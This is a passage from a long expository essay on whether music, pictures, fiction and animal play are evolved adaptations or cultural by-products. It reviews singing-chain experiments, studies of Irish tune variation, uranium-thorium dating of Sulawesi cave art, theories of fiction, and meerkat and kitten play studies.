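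*Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution* (Anglada-Tort, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) studied this process under controlled conditions, using an online version of the game of telephone. A participant heard a few computer-generated tones and sang them back. Software converted the sung pitches into new tones and played them to the next participant. The first melodies were random and were not restricted to the notes of any scale. 1,797 people in the United States and India took part in 12 experiments, which followed 3,424 melodies.

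In the basic experiment, three-note melodies passed through ten singers and came to use a smaller set of intervals. The share of intervals wider than a fifth (seven semitones) fell from 36% to 12%. The singers also made smaller copying errors as the melodies became easier to sing and remember. Five-note melodies tended to turn into arches, rising and then falling. When the number of notes could change, melodies of ten to twelve notes almost disappeared, and those of six or seven became the most common. Small sets of notes, small steps and arched melodies are common in music around the world.

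Anglada-Tort and colleagues ran further experiments to find the causes. When people matched the tones by moving a slider instead of singing, large intervals came to dominate, including leaps of about an octave, so the preference for small steps depends heavily on the voice. Memory also matters, since the intervals ended up about two semitones smaller when participants had to listen to five or ten seconds of random tones before they sang. The researchers also simulated changes guided only by people's ratings of how pleasant the intervals sounded. The simulation reproduced some of the favourite intervals but not the overall pattern.

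The participants' musical cultures also affected the melodies. Intervals averaged 5.7 semitones in the American chains and 3.3 in the Indian ones, just as South Indian melodies use smaller intervals than Western ones. When participants repeatedly copied their own singing instead, their personal quirks survived, the melodies stayed varied, and the two countries differed less. Passing a melody between people removed the quirks and strengthened whatever the singers had in common, which made melodies more alike within each country and less alike between the two.

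These experiments show how common features of melody could arise without selection for a taste for arches or small steps. They cannot show that music began this way, because every participant had heard music since infancy. Verhoef and Ravignani (2021) found some evidence that most of seven widespread melodic features emerge when people learn and pass on sounds made with a slide whistle. Their title, *Melodic Universals Emerge or Are Sustained Through Cultural Evolution*, leaves open whether transmission creates such features or maintains existing ones.

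The singers in these chains had to copy whatever they heard, whereas people normally choose which songs to learn. Marjieh, Anglada-Tort and colleagues added this choice in *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025). They arranged melodies in networks of 49 positions, each linked to four others. A participant at one position heard its current melody and those of its four neighbours, chose one and sang it. Other people then rated the melodies. In chains without a choice, the most common melodic shape was a zigzag, which listeners liked least. In the networks, one of the two best-liked shapes spread until it made up about 30% of the melodies.

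Marjieh and colleagues then removed one part of the process at a time. The results became less pleasant when the computer chose the melody at random. They also became less pleasant when people chose the melodies but the computer replaced the singing with random errors of the usual size. Singers' errors were evidently more likely than random ones to turn a melody into something people liked.

The shape of the network also affected the melodies. In a network of small, loosely connected cliques, neighbouring melodies were more alike, but the network as a whole had more variety. Local styles can therefore develop among people who start with the same melodies and much the same tastes. The participants did not know they were copying each other, so neither prestige nor group loyalty played any part.

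### Irish tunes and proteins

Experiments of this kind last for only a few rounds of copying, but folk musicians have passed on some tunes for generations. *Contrasting statistical patterns in melodic and molecular evolution* (McBride and Fitch, 2026) compares 40,000 variants of Irish dance tunes using methods that biologists apply to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, much as a melody is a chain of notes. When a gene mutates, one amino acid may replace another, and selection removes many of the changes that stop the protein from working. Researchers can line up related versions of a protein or a tune to see which parts change and which stay the same.

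The most common notes in tunes change least. The correlation between how common a note is and how readily it changes is −0.95, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Amino acids have no such simple pattern (their correlation is a weak 0.30, which could be due to chance), because each has several chemical properties that matter. Tryptophan, for instance, is rare because it takes cells a lot of energy to make. McBride and Fitch suggest that the stable notes help musicians recognise a tune's key and so remember the rest. A computer program for identifying keys was 34 percentage points more accurate when it used a tune's ten most stable notes than when it used the ten least stable.

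Notes and amino acids also differ in what tends to replace them. An amino acid is usually replaced by one with similar chemistry, and a note by one of similar pitch. Adjusted for how common each note is, replacements become about 20% rarer with each additional semitone between the two notes, although notes an octave apart replace each other more often than this rule predicts.

The stable notes in a tune come at regular intervals, on the strong beats, whereas the stable places in a protein look scattered along the chain because they depend on how it folds. Dancers need the beat but not a particular pitch on it, so McBride and Fitch think the notes on strong beats form a skeleton by which people recognise the tune. A wrong note there would also be especially noticeable when several musicians play together. Distant parts of a protein often change together because they touch when it folds. This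 also happens in tunes, because a musician who alters a phrase tends to alter it again when it repeats.

The memory and skeleton explanations are hypotheses that fit the patterns, and McBride and Fitch propose experiments to test them. Irish dance tunes are also unusually regular, which made it possible to line them up. Many changes to a protein stop it from working in the body, but a tune with a few different notes is still good to dance to, so what people can remember, play and recognise has more influence on how it changes. Irish musicians also value improvisation and vary tunes on purpose, whereas genetic mutations do not occur because an organism would benefit from them.

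Different parts of music can change separately. In *Do Melody and Rhythm Coevolve?*, Lee, Polak and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,628 songs from 59 countries, each popular in only one of them, and found that countries with more varied melodies did not tend to have more varied rhythms.

### How distortion became desirable

So far, cultural change has mostly favoured melodies that are easy to sing or pleasant to hear. The distorted electric guitar is harder to explain, because it imitates a sound that people evolved to find alarming. When an animal forces a lot of air through its throat, its vocal folds vibrate irregularly and its voice turns harsh. Bryant and Smaldino (2025) point out in *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* that such sounds signal strong emotion in many species and are hard to ignore or get used to. Babies' cries contain these sounds, which help make adults want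 to stop the crying.

Distorted music keeps some of this effect. In an experiment that Bryant and Smaldino describe, listeners heard emotionally neutral ten-second pieces, some of which became distorted halfway through. They rated the distorted versions as more agitated and more negative. When other listeners heard the same music with videos of dull events, such as someone turning a newspaper page, distortion no longer made the music seem more agitated but still made it seem more negative.

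Musicians in many places have nevertheless sought out harsh sounds. Players of the mbira, an African instrument with plucked metal tongues, often attach bottle caps that buzz, and singers who play forceful men in Chinese opera use a kind of growl. In blues and rock, distortion seems to have begun by accident, when speakers were damaged on the road and cheap amplifiers were turned up too loud. Some players liked the gritty sound, which made the guitar stand out, and began to produce it on purpose. Manufacturers then built it into amplifiers, and from the early 1960s they sold fuzz pedals that distorted the guitar's signal. Later musicians went much further. The Japanese noise artist Merzbow, for example, has recorded a six-minute piece with no recognisable rhythm or melody.

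Bryant and Smaldino compare the acquired taste for distortion with the taste for spicy food, which people learn to enjoy although it activates pain receptors. They think the initial unpleasantness can even be an advantage, because punks or metal fans can set themselves apart with a sound that takes time to appreciate and that outsiders dislike.

They use a computer model to show how two groups' tastes could separate. Each simulated person *i* has a trait *x*ᵢ, such as how much distortion to use, and meets a partner *j*. The person's payoff is

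*V*ᵢ = e^(−α(*x*ᵢ − θ)²) · e^(−β(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²) + 1 − e^(−γ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²)

Here θ is the amount that works best for some practical purpose, and *x̄* is the other group's average. The payoff rises as a person gets closer to θ and to the partner, and further from the other group. The numbers α, β and γ set how quickly each effect changes with distance. After each round, people copy others with high payoffs, usually from their own group.

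Suppose that θ and the other group's average are both 0, and that partners always match. Someone who stays at 0 gets a payoff of 1. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.05, someone who moves to 5 gets e^(−0.5) + 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 1.32, so being different is better. If α is 0.06, the same move gives only about 0.94, so staying is better. In the full simulations, the two groups likewise separated when α was 0.02 and both settled near 0 when it was 0.06.

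The model shows that a wish to be different can split a shared taste, but it assumes this wish. Without it (γ = 0), the groups always converge. Bryant and Smaldino also fixed the two groups in advance, whereas real musical scenes form and divide as tastes change. The simulated people copy whatever benefits them and do not enjoy anything, so the model can explain why someone might start playing distorted music but not how that person comes to love it.

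### New goals or new means?

One could argue that culture only finds new ways to satisfy old desires. The melodies in the singing networks drifted towards what people could easily sing and already liked. Distortion affects listeners because it triggers an ancient response to harsh voices, and fans may use it to gain friends and status. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* found that songs resemble each other partly because their cultures are related and partly because people use them for the same purposes. The best example is Northern Aché parents, who have no lullabies but still want to calm their babies and do so by other means.

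The best case for new goals is lifelong devotion to one style. Imagine a girl who starts listening to death metal at 15 because her friends do. At 60 she has lost touch with them and nobody she knows admires the music, but she still spends her savings on records and travels abroad to hear bands. Suppose in the replacement test she were offered company, respect and excitement from some other source, and she refused to give up metal. She would then value metal for its own sake, which is a goal nobody could have had before people invented the style.

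She might refuse the offer even if it included another style that would thrill her just as much and bring back the same memories. Her refusal would be evidence against the sceptical view that she still wants an old reward, such as a thrill or a reminder of her youth, and that metal merely happens to trigger it. A sceptic could reply that she really wants only the satisfaction of hearing metal. But by that reasoning, parents want only the satisfaction of seeing their children do well, and no attachment to anything in the world would count as a goal.

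A harder objection is that she may still think of herself as a metal fan, and so enjoy belonging to a group even when she listens alone. Researchers could study this by following fans who leave a scene. If most soon lost interest in the music, that would suggest they had mainly wanted to belong. Probably some would stop listening and others would carry on, since people take up the same music for different reasons.

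Culture seems to have created a new goal for those who carry on, although it relied on an evolved ability to learn new tastes. The goal is also much further from what selection rewarded than ice cream is, because ice cream is still sweet and fatty. Someone who knew only how people evolved to react to screams and growls would have expected them to avoid distorted guitars.

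## Cave pictures and invented stories

Prehistoric musicians left almost nothing behind except a few flutes, but marks on rock can last for tens of thousands of years, so researchers have physical evidence of how long people have been making pictures and ornaments. Storytelling left no direct trace before writing, although some of the oldest painted scenes look like episodes from a story.

### The oldest pictures and ornaments

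In January 2026 a team of Indonesian and Australian researchers announced that a hand stencil in a limestone cave on Muna, a small island off Sulawesi in Indonesia, is at least 67,800 years old. People make such stencils by holding a hand against the rock and blowing pigment around it. According to Griffith University, whose archaeologists helped lead the work, somebody later narrowed the outlines of the fingers so the hand looks like a claw. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* reports that a nearby stencil is about 60,900 years old.

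Sulawesi still held the record in October, when The Jakarta Post's *The world's oldest cave paintings in Sulawesi under threat of wildfires* (2026) appeared. The size of its lead depends on the comparison. Griffith University reports that the stencil is at least 15,000 years older than the team's previous find in the region, whereas Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026) reports that it is only about 1,100 years older than the previous record. The smaller figure probably comes from a comparison with paintings in three Spanish caves, which another team reported to be more than 65,000 years old. That age would make them the work of Neanderthals, but the dates are still disputed.

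The oldest known picture of something recognisable, also from Sulawesi, is a painting of human-like figures around a pig, which Oktaviana, Joannes-Boyau and colleagues describe in *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (2024). A few much older stones look vaguely like women. *Cultural and Species Differences in Gazing Patterns for Marked and Decorated Objects* mentions two that may be more than 250,000 years old, but nobody has clearly shown that humans shaped them.

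Ornaments and abstract patterns are older than pictures. Ancient Art Archive's *Questions About the World's Oldest Cave Art Dates* lists African evidence that people used red ochre more than 230,000 years ago, made paint 100,000 years ago and engraved abstract patterns 77,000 years ago. The oldest known beads are sea shells from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* dates them to about 142,000 years ago, while Campmas, Lebon and colleagues (2026) date them to more than 147,000 years ago in *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave*.

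Campmas and colleagues also had to show that a shell in a cave was an ornament and not the remains of a meal. They studied 281 small shells of three species from one layer of El Mnasra, another Moroccan cave. The layer formed between about 115,000 and 94,000 years ago and contains no sediment from the sea, so people must have carried the shells in. The animals inside were hardly worth eating. The researchers found smoothed holes, patches worn flat by rubbing, or traces of pigment on 154 of the shells. Many shells had no hole, but some of these were worn too, so people may have fixed them to things without threading them.

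### Dating a cave painting

The dates from Sulawesi come from calcite, a mineral that dripping water leaves behind as a crust over the paint. Fresh calcite contains a little uranium and almost no thorium. As the uranium decays it produces thorium-230, so the proportion of thorium rises with age. Thorium-230 is itself radioactive, and half of it decays in about 75,600 years. In the simplest case, in which the calcite starts without thorium and the uranium's radioactivity stays constant, the ratio of the thorium's radioactivity to the uranium's after *t* years is

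R = 1 − e^(−0.693*t*/75,600)

The paint must be at least as old as the crust on top of it, so researchers date the crust and subtract the margin of error to get a minimum age for the paint. For the scene with the pig, they measured 53,500 years, give or take 2,300, so the minimum age is 51,200 years, the figure in the paper's title.

If water later washes uranium out of the crust, the method makes the crust appear older than it is. For calcite that is really 60,000 years old, R is about 0.42. If a tenth of the uranium has recently leached away, R rises to 0.47 and the crust appears to be about 69,000 years old. The date is then no longer a guaranteed minimum for the painting, although the anthropologist John Hawks points out in *Rock art may be far older than modern humans in Sulawesi* that the painting might still be as old as the date suggests, since the crust may have formed long after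 it.

Researchers usually check for leaching by dating several layers of the crust. Leaching from outside should affect the outermost layer most and make it look older than the layers beneath, and Hawks notes that the crust over the Muna stencils doesn't show this pattern. Georges Sauvet, a French specialist in prehistoric art, replied in March 2026 that this check misses leaching that affects the whole crust equally. He pointed to another painted pig on Sulawesi, where four slices through the crust gave nearly the same age. The team answers that it uses a laser to map the uranium and avoid damaged areas, and that leaching would have scattered the measurements. Ancient Art Archive is most impressed by the agreement among results from many caves over years of fieldwork.

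That agreement is good evidence against occasional errors but weaker evidence against a possible bias in the method itself. Sauvet wants a second method to confirm every date, according to Live Science's *Scientists claimed the world's oldest rock art is 67,800 years old*. That is reasonable but hard to do, because ochre contains no carbon for radiocarbon dating. The African beads and engravings are safer evidence of early ornament, since their ages do not depend on thin crusts of calcite.

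### From dates to motives

Even an exact date would not show who made the stencil. Oktaviana's team thinks modern humans did, partly because the team regards such art as a sign that modern humans were present. But Hawks argues that stone tools on Sulawesi show no change between some time before 130,000 years ago and about 40,000 years ago, so the artists may have belonged to a population already living there, possibly the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans.

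It is even harder to tell why people made these pictures. Adam Brumm, who co-led the Muna study, says the meaning of the clawed fingers is a matter for speculation, but suggests that they might express a close connection between people and animals. *Mark Making and Human Becoming* criticises how often archaeologists treat early marks as proof of symbolic thought. A person might scratch a pattern to record something, to mark a possession, or because scratching is pleasant.

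The great age of art does not show that selection favoured it. At 25 years to a generation, about 2,700 generations separate us from the Muna stencil. That is long enough for a taste for pictures to evolve, but a practice can be as old as fire-making without being an adaptation. The dates do rule out explanations that trace the origin of art to farming, cities or some change that took place only in Ice Age Europe. We cannot tell from them whether people decorated their bodies before they painted walls, because paintings on skin, bark or sand would have vanished.

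Tylén and colleagues showed present-day participants patterns engraved at Blombos Cave and Diepkloof in South Africa over a span of more than 30,000 years. In five experiments, the later patterns were easier to notice, remember and copy than the earlier ones, but no easier to tell apart. Signs with different meanings need to be easy to tell apart, so the patterns look more like decoration in a shared style than a code. *Lessons for Theory from Scientific Domains Where Evidence is Sparse or Indirect* summarises the results as favouring aesthetic and group-identity uses over communication about particular things.

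*Neuroimaging supports the representational nature of the earliest human engravings* gives more support to the idea that early engravings had meaning. It reports that looking at them activates the brain's visual areas much as looking at objects does. But the volunteers in all these studies had grown up among pictures and writing, so they may see representations in marks that represented nothing to the engravers.

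### Why people make and like pictures

Pinker extends his cheesecake argument from music to the visual arts. People evolved to like the look of safe and fertile landscapes, to pay attention to faces, and to enjoy clear patterns that help them make sense of what they see. Pictures supply these sights without the real landscape or person. A mask needs only two spots above a third to engage the brain's face recognition, and a carver can then make the eyes or mouth larger than any in nature.

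Cartoons provide some evidence for this. Adults find babies cute partly because of their round faces and big eyes. When experimenters altered photographs of babies to exaggerate these features, viewers rated them cuter and felt more inclined to look after them. Mickey Mouse's head and eyes also grew larger over the decades, perhaps because his artists gradually discovered that these features appealed to people. Selection presumably did not favour a liking for cartoon mice, so their appeal is probably a by-product of our response to babies.

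Ellen Dissanayake, a scholar of the arts, starts from what people do rather than the objects they leave. In her account, people everywhere "make special" by taking ordinary things, movements or words and shaping, repeating, exaggerating and elaborating them. They do this especially when something matters greatly and is beyond their control, such as an illness or a hunt. She argues that doing it together calms people and binds them to one another, so selection favoured people inclined to join in. On this view, a painted body or a decorated spear is as much art as a picture.

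The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in *The Art Instinct* (2009) that art is an instinct that evolved partly through mate choice. According to *The Peacock Problem* in The American Scholar, he held that artistic skill shows off qualities such as intelligence, wit, dexterity and imagination, much as a bower shows off the bowerbird. Dissanayake (2014), in *Denis Dutton*, praised the book's observations but thought it failed to show that art had been adaptive. In her view, it dealt more with the experience of beauty than with making art or taking part in it, and Dutton's twelve criteria for art were too general to explain how any particular behaviour evolved.

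Each account makes predictions that the others do not require. If pictures are a by-product, people's taste in them should follow their taste in real landscapes, faces and surfaces, and should change when that taste changes. If Dissanayake is right, communities should decorate most when they face danger or uncertainty, and people who make something together should become closer than people who only look at it or who share another equally absorbing task. Dutton's account implies that viewers care who made a work and how difficult it was to make, and that artistic skill attracts better partners. The studies of artists and Papuan carvers did not settle whether skill has that effect.

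The archaeological evidence fits Dissanayake's account a little better than Dutton's. Anybody can make a hand stencil by blowing pigment from the mouth over a hand, so stencils are a poor test of talent, while beads and shared engraving styles could easily have marked membership of a group. But beads can also make their wearer attractive, and archaeologists can't recover what people felt when they put them on. Different accounts may also be true of different traits. A liking for bright colour could be a by-product even if selection later favoured people who enjoyed painting one another before a ceremony.

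### Fiction as training for the mind

*Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* defines fiction as a partly false story whose teller intends the audience to recognise it as such, unlike a lie or a mistake. Fiction raises a problem that pictures of valleys and faces do not, because animals need accurate information, yet people care about stories they know to be untrue. In 1841, for example, six thousand New Yorkers crowded the docks to meet the last instalment of *The Old Curiosity Shop*, anxious about a girl they knew did not exist.

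In *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?*, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) say that for years they used the arts in their lectures as a standard example of a by-product, and they still think that Pinker's view explains much about the arts. They changed their minds because people set aside their concern for truth so selectively. People would not read the *Wall Street Journal* if they knew its figures were false, but they happily read novels. Fiction also engages the emotions without triggering the matching actions, as when a film frightens an audience but nobody runs from the cinema. Tooby and Cosmides take this orderly separation of emotion from action as a sign of design.

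They argue that a brain needs a great deal of tuning before it works well, and that genes cannot supply all the necessary information. Selection could instead give people an appetite for experiences that do the tuning. Each mental ability would then have a functional mode, in which it does its job, as when somebody speaks to ask for food, and an organizational mode, in which the skill develops, as when a baby babbles. Behaviour in the organizational mode looks pointless because its benefit is a change inside the brain. It should appeal most to people who are young, safe and well fed, since they have the fewest urgent needs and the most time to benefit.

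Tooby and Cosmides propose that people find a thing beautiful if it has features that, in ancestral conditions, signalled that it was useful to keep looking or listening even without a practical reason. Stars, fire and running water may please us because they have looked and sounded much the same in every generation. A brain with built-in expectations of how they look and sound could compare these with what it sees and hears and correct any difference, as an engineer uses a test pattern to adjust a screen. Attention with a practical purpose seems to work differently. Mark Twain complained that once he had learned to read the Mississippi as a river pilot, he could no longer see its beauty.

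Stories can give people experience that would be rare, slow or dangerous to get in person. A reader of *Lord Jim* can learn how it feels to have acted as a coward in front of others. But readers could also mistake a story's false details for facts about the world, so the mind has to keep those details separate from what it knows. Tooby and Cosmides call this *decoupling*. It lets a reader of *King Lear* learn that the daughter who makes no show of her love may be the devoted one, without concluding that women called Cordelia are reliable.

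The proposal is ingenious but difficult to test. Tooby and Cosmides grant that many modern entertainments may improve nothing, because people respond to signs that an experience *would have been* instructive in the past, just as they respond to a food's flavour even when the manufacturer has removed the nutrients. An experiment showing that novels taught readers nothing would therefore not refute the proposal.

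### Fiction as entertainment

Dubourg and Baumard (2022), in *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?*, reject the training account because it doesn't require stories to be false. True stories can also pass on knowledge about animals, food or other people, and will do it better because listeners can trust the details. Military planners and engineers regularly imagine possible futures without writing fiction. Science-fiction writers choose alien invasions over more likely dangers to hold an audience. Dubourg and Baumard add that fiction usually has only small effects on beliefs and behaviour, and that studies found no difference in helpfulness between people who watched fictional films and those who watched documentaries.

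They also argue, less convincingly, that if greater social skill had been useful, selection would have given people more of it directly rather than through stories. But evolved abilities often need experience to develop. Children have an evolved ability to learn language, for example, and still need to hear people talk. Tooby and Cosmides could also reply that someone inventing a story can choose the most instructive case, instead of being limited to what has happened to somebody. A harder problem for them is that fiction has become less realistic. *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* uses 65,000 works to track how stories have moved further from reality over the centuries, which one would not expect if they were practice for real life.

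Dubourg and Baumard compare fiction to a kayak. People invented kayaks because they wanted fish and had the hands and foresight to build them, not because they had evolved an instinct for kayak building. Storytellers likewise take what already interests people, such as danger, gossip, romance or unknown places, and exaggerate it. Because storytellers compete for attention, each generation copies and strengthens what worked. Godzilla has grown taller from film to film, and Hollywood's shots became shorter over 75 years, which holds viewers' visual attention.

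Dubourg and Baumard do not regard this as a pure by-product view, because they think both storytellers and audiences benefit. A good storyteller gains a reputation, allies or money, and audiences can use their favourite stories to show what kind of people they are and to find others like them. Dubourg and Baumard also suggest that fiction has little downside for its audience, since people don't seem to give up sleep or meals for it, though some readers do stay up late to finish a novel. These benefits come from what people do with stories, so the liking itself can still be a by-product of older interests, as Pinker argued.

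### A test with imaginary worlds

Many of the most successful modern stories, such as *Harry Potter* and *Star Wars*, have invented settings. In *Exploratory preferences explain the human fascination for imaginary worlds in fictional stories*, Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues (2023) tested whether such settings appeal to the same curiosity that leads people to explore real places. If so, the people who most like exploring should also like these stories most.

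One study began with 9,424 films. One program learned from hand-labelled examples to detect imaginary worlds, with an error rate of about 9%. Another sorted the films into seven groups by the wording of their plot summaries, without using the first program's results. One group contained 71% of the films with imaginary worlds, and words related to exploration were more common in its summaries than in those of the other groups.

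The researchers then used Facebook data on the average personality, age and sex of the people who liked each of 846 films. Fans of films with imaginary worlds scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity, so there was still a good deal of overlap with fans of other films. They were also more likely to be men. Age made no difference on its own, but the average age of a film's fans ranged only from about 18 to 33.

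In the last study, which was preregistered, Dubourg and colleagues recruited 350 people online and kept 230 after exclusions, fewer than the 319 they had planned. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about curiosity and exploration liked imaginary worlds more, as did younger people, men and people high in openness. Richer participants were more curious but, contrary to the prediction, did not like imaginary worlds more. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists affluence among the factors supported by the evidence. Unhappier people did not like imaginary worlds more either, which is modest evidence against the idea that fantasy is mainly an escape.

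These results make it likely that fantasy appeals to curiosity about places. They do not show that fiction is entertainment rather than training, because Tooby and Cosmides would expect much the same results. If imaginary worlds exercised a talent for exploration, curious and young people should also enjoy them most. A better experiment would give some people fantasy novels and others equally gripping true accounts of travel, then compare how well the two groups found their way around an unfamiliar town. Dubourg and Baumard would find it hard to explain a clear advantage for the fantasy readers.

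### From painted pigs to abstract art

Pictures and stories both use older interests in faces, places and other people's affairs, so the simplest explanation of their origin is that they began as by-products. The best evidence that they were more than by-products is how easily people keep fiction apart from fact. But selection may have favoured that ability because it also helps people make plans and understand others' false beliefs.

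People want different things from stories. A reader who wanted only to understand people better should be willing to take a pill that gave the same understanding, and stop reading. The New Yorkers on the docks wanted to know what happened to Little Nell, and they would not have learned that from such a pill. *Star Wars* fans have written more than 175,000 pages of an online encyclopedia about places they can never visit. Some of them may enjoy the company or standing this brings, but it is hard to believe that all of them would stop if they had enough friends.

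A picture that imitates something valuable is the shortest *distance* from what selection rewarded. A painted pig looks like food but can't be eaten, much as sucralose tastes sweet but provides almost no calories. Someone who knew what our ancestors ate and feared could have guessed that people would like pictures of game, green valleys and faces, and the hunters of Sulawesi did paint pigs.

Abstract art is much harder to predict. Tooby and Cosmides's test patterns might explain a fondness for pure colours or regular shapes, and a wish for status might explain some purchases. Neither explains why a person would return every week to look at the same grey canvas. Dutton thought much recent art had gone astray because artists were determined to shock, and he hoped Darwinian aesthetics would restore beauty and skill. But the history of a taste does not settle whether the taste is good, and abstraction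 long predates modern art. The engraved patterns from Blombos are some 25,000 years older than the earliest known picture of an animal, although they may have meant something to the people who made them.

Some admirers of the grey canvas surely want to seem cultivated. But suppose one admirer keeps it in a bedroom that nobody else enters, learns that it is worthless, and still refuses to exchange it for an equally restful view. She wants the painting for its own sake, and nobody would have predicted that desire from a list of what helped our ancestors survive and breed.

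## Play in young animals

Tooby and Cosmides suggested that stories train the mind, much as babbling prepares a baby to speak. Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether animal play is training of this kind. They can also run experiments on animals that they could not run on people, such as raising kittens without toys.

Play needs an explanation because it has disadvantages. In Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007), the biologist Lynda Sharpe describes two meerkat pups in the Kalahari Desert who were playing far from their burrow when an eagle appeared overhead, though they got back in time. Play also uses energy that pups could put into growing, and larger pups become better foragers than their siblings and are more likely to breed.

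### What counts as play

For a long time biologists recognised play mainly by whether an animal seemed to be having fun, which works better for dogs than for fish. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, sets out five criteria instead, and counts a behaviour as play only if it meets all of them:

1. The behaviour is not fully functional at the time. A kitten that pounces on a ball of wool gets nothing to eat.
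2. The animal does it voluntarily, finds it rewarding, or does it for its own sake. Any one of these is enough.
3. It differs from the serious version of the same behaviour. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or clumsy, appear earlier in life, or have an unusual target.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way, as a caged animal does when it paces up and down.
5. The animal starts when it is healthy, has enough to eat and is not under severe stress. Mild stress, such as boredom, may encourage play.

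By these criteria, a baby learning to walk and an adult doodling are both playing. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington was also playing when she shook old shoes the way a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them, and when she had a tug-of-war with her favourite keeper. A turtle at the same zoo banged a basketball around his tank for years. Burghardt also accepts that some invertebrates play. Octopuses handle LEGO blocks and bounce floating balls with jets of water, and young female wasps wrestle briefly in the months before they compete seriously for territory. But biologists have never seen most species play, and play seems to have evolved many times.

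The claims that insects play depend on how one reads the second criterion. Observers can easily see a wasp start wrestling without any obvious prompting, but finding out whether she enjoys it is much harder. Burghardt also mentions honeybees that practise taking off before their first successful flight, but they might simply be trying to fly before they are able to.

Because play must be incompletely functional by definition, it is hard to discover what it is for. Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, point out that biologists define most behaviour by what it achieves, such as feeding or courtship, but define play partly by its lack of consequences. If researchers found that some kind of leaping immediately helped young animals to survive, they would have less reason to call it play. Any benefit must therefore be partial or come later in life, when it is difficult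 to trace. In a later definition, Burghardt calls play "seemingly non-functional", which leaves more room for a benefit that nobody has found yet. Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024) adopt this definition for their research on orangutans in *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*.

### Spare energy, practice and surprises

Herbert Spencer, who traced music to impassioned speech, also thought that play uses up energy an animal does not need for anything else. Spare energy might explain why well-fed young animals are so lively, but it does not by itself explain why lion cubs stalk and pounce while antelope fawns gallop and leap.

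Karl Groos proposed in the 1890s that young animals play to practise and perfect the instinctive behaviour they will need as adults. This *practice hypothesis* explains why cubs play at hunting and fawns play at running away. It also predicts that animals that play more will later be better at the serious version of what they played at.

According to a more recent proposal, play is *training for the unexpected*. St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025), in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, explain that playing animals often put themselves in awkward positions, for example by twisting in mid-air or giving up an advantage in a play fight, and then have to recover. If so, play should mainly make animals more flexible in new situations, and a playful kitten would not necessarily become better at catching mice.

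Burghardt developed his *surplus resource theory* after wondering why reptiles play so little. A young reptile usually has no parent to feed or protect it, and its metabolic rate is about a tenth of a typical mammal's. Many young mammals have milk, protection, free time, bodies capable of sustained exertion and a large stock of instinctive movements. Burghardt thinks play can arise in these conditions from boredom, immature behaviour or excess energy, without having any lasting effect. Selection may later favour some forms of play because they keep the animal fit or help it develop, in which case play began as a by-product and became an exaptation.

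Comparisons between species give this theory some support. The neuroscientist Sergio Pellis told Knowable Magazine that octopuses seem to play little in the wild, where they are busy hiding and finding food, but play readily with toys in a tank. Howler monkeys spend much of their time digesting leaves and seldom play, unlike the fruit-eating spider monkeys that live near them. But Burghardt's fifth criterion counts behavior as play only if the animal is relaxed and well fed, so the finding that such animals play the most is partly true by definition.

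Changing the food supply is a stronger test. Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, gave wild meerkats extra food for 48 weeks. These animals played more than twice as much as meerkats that got no extra food. A shorter experiment showed that the increase came partly from the extra energy itself, not just from having more free time.

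Other animals do not follow this pattern. In *Play in the domestic cat is enhanced by rationing of the mother* (1990), mother cats received about 80% of their normal energy intake. Their kittens played more than other litters that the same mothers raised with unlimited food. Bissonnette (2020), in *Adult polar bear behaviour*, describes adult polar bears near Hudson Bay playing with each other while fasting.

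These cases count against a simple version of Spencer's idea. Burghardt's theory fits them more easily, because a fasting bear may have plenty of fat and little to do. But if energy, time, safety and boredom can all explain play, researchers need to predict which will matter for a given species. The kittens' play might also fit the practice hypothesis, since kittens with a hungry mother may soon have to hunt for themselves.

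### Kittens without toys and meerkats with painted tails

Caro (1980), in *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation*, tested whether playing with objects makes cats better hunters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that kittens raised with and without toys hunted equally well as adults. In a doctoral thesis on the same subject, Caro found that experience with real prey and the mother's presence both helped. But cats that had met one kind of prey as kittens gained little skill with other kinds. If practice on one kind of live prey hardly prepares a cat to catch another, it is unsurprising that practice on a toy doesn't help.

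The experiment tested the effect of toys, not of play in general. A kitten without toys can still stalk its littermates, which may provide all the practice it needs.

Sharpe followed 45 meerkat pups from eight litters throughout their lives to test a wider range of benefits. In *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* (2005), she reports that play fighting did not make them better at fighting later. Meerkats that won the dominant breeding position had played no more often, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated.

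Play did not make the meerkats friendlier either. When pups competed for food, they were just as likely to attack a favourite playmate as any other pup. Playful meerkats did not stay longer in their group or do more for it, and those that left did not tend to leave with their most frequent playmates. A pup called Bandit, who played relatively little, became the most dedicated babysitter in his group.

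Sharpe argued that fighting skill and group harmony matter so much to meerkats that, if play does not improve them in meerkats, it probably does not in any mammal. That goes further than her evidence allows. Even if all 45 pups had lived long enough to count, a study of that size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and a small advantage in fighting could still matter over many generations. Pellis also suspects, from research on rats, ground squirrels and other rodents, that young animals need only a little play to develop normally. If the same is true of meerkats, all of Sharpe's pups may have played enough, and comparing them would not show what happens to pups that play less than they need.

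### Playful bears and lonely rats

Robert Fagen studied brown bears on Admiralty Island in Alaska for ten years. According to the National Institute for Play, he found that cubs that played more had better long-term survival, even allowing for differences in maternal care.

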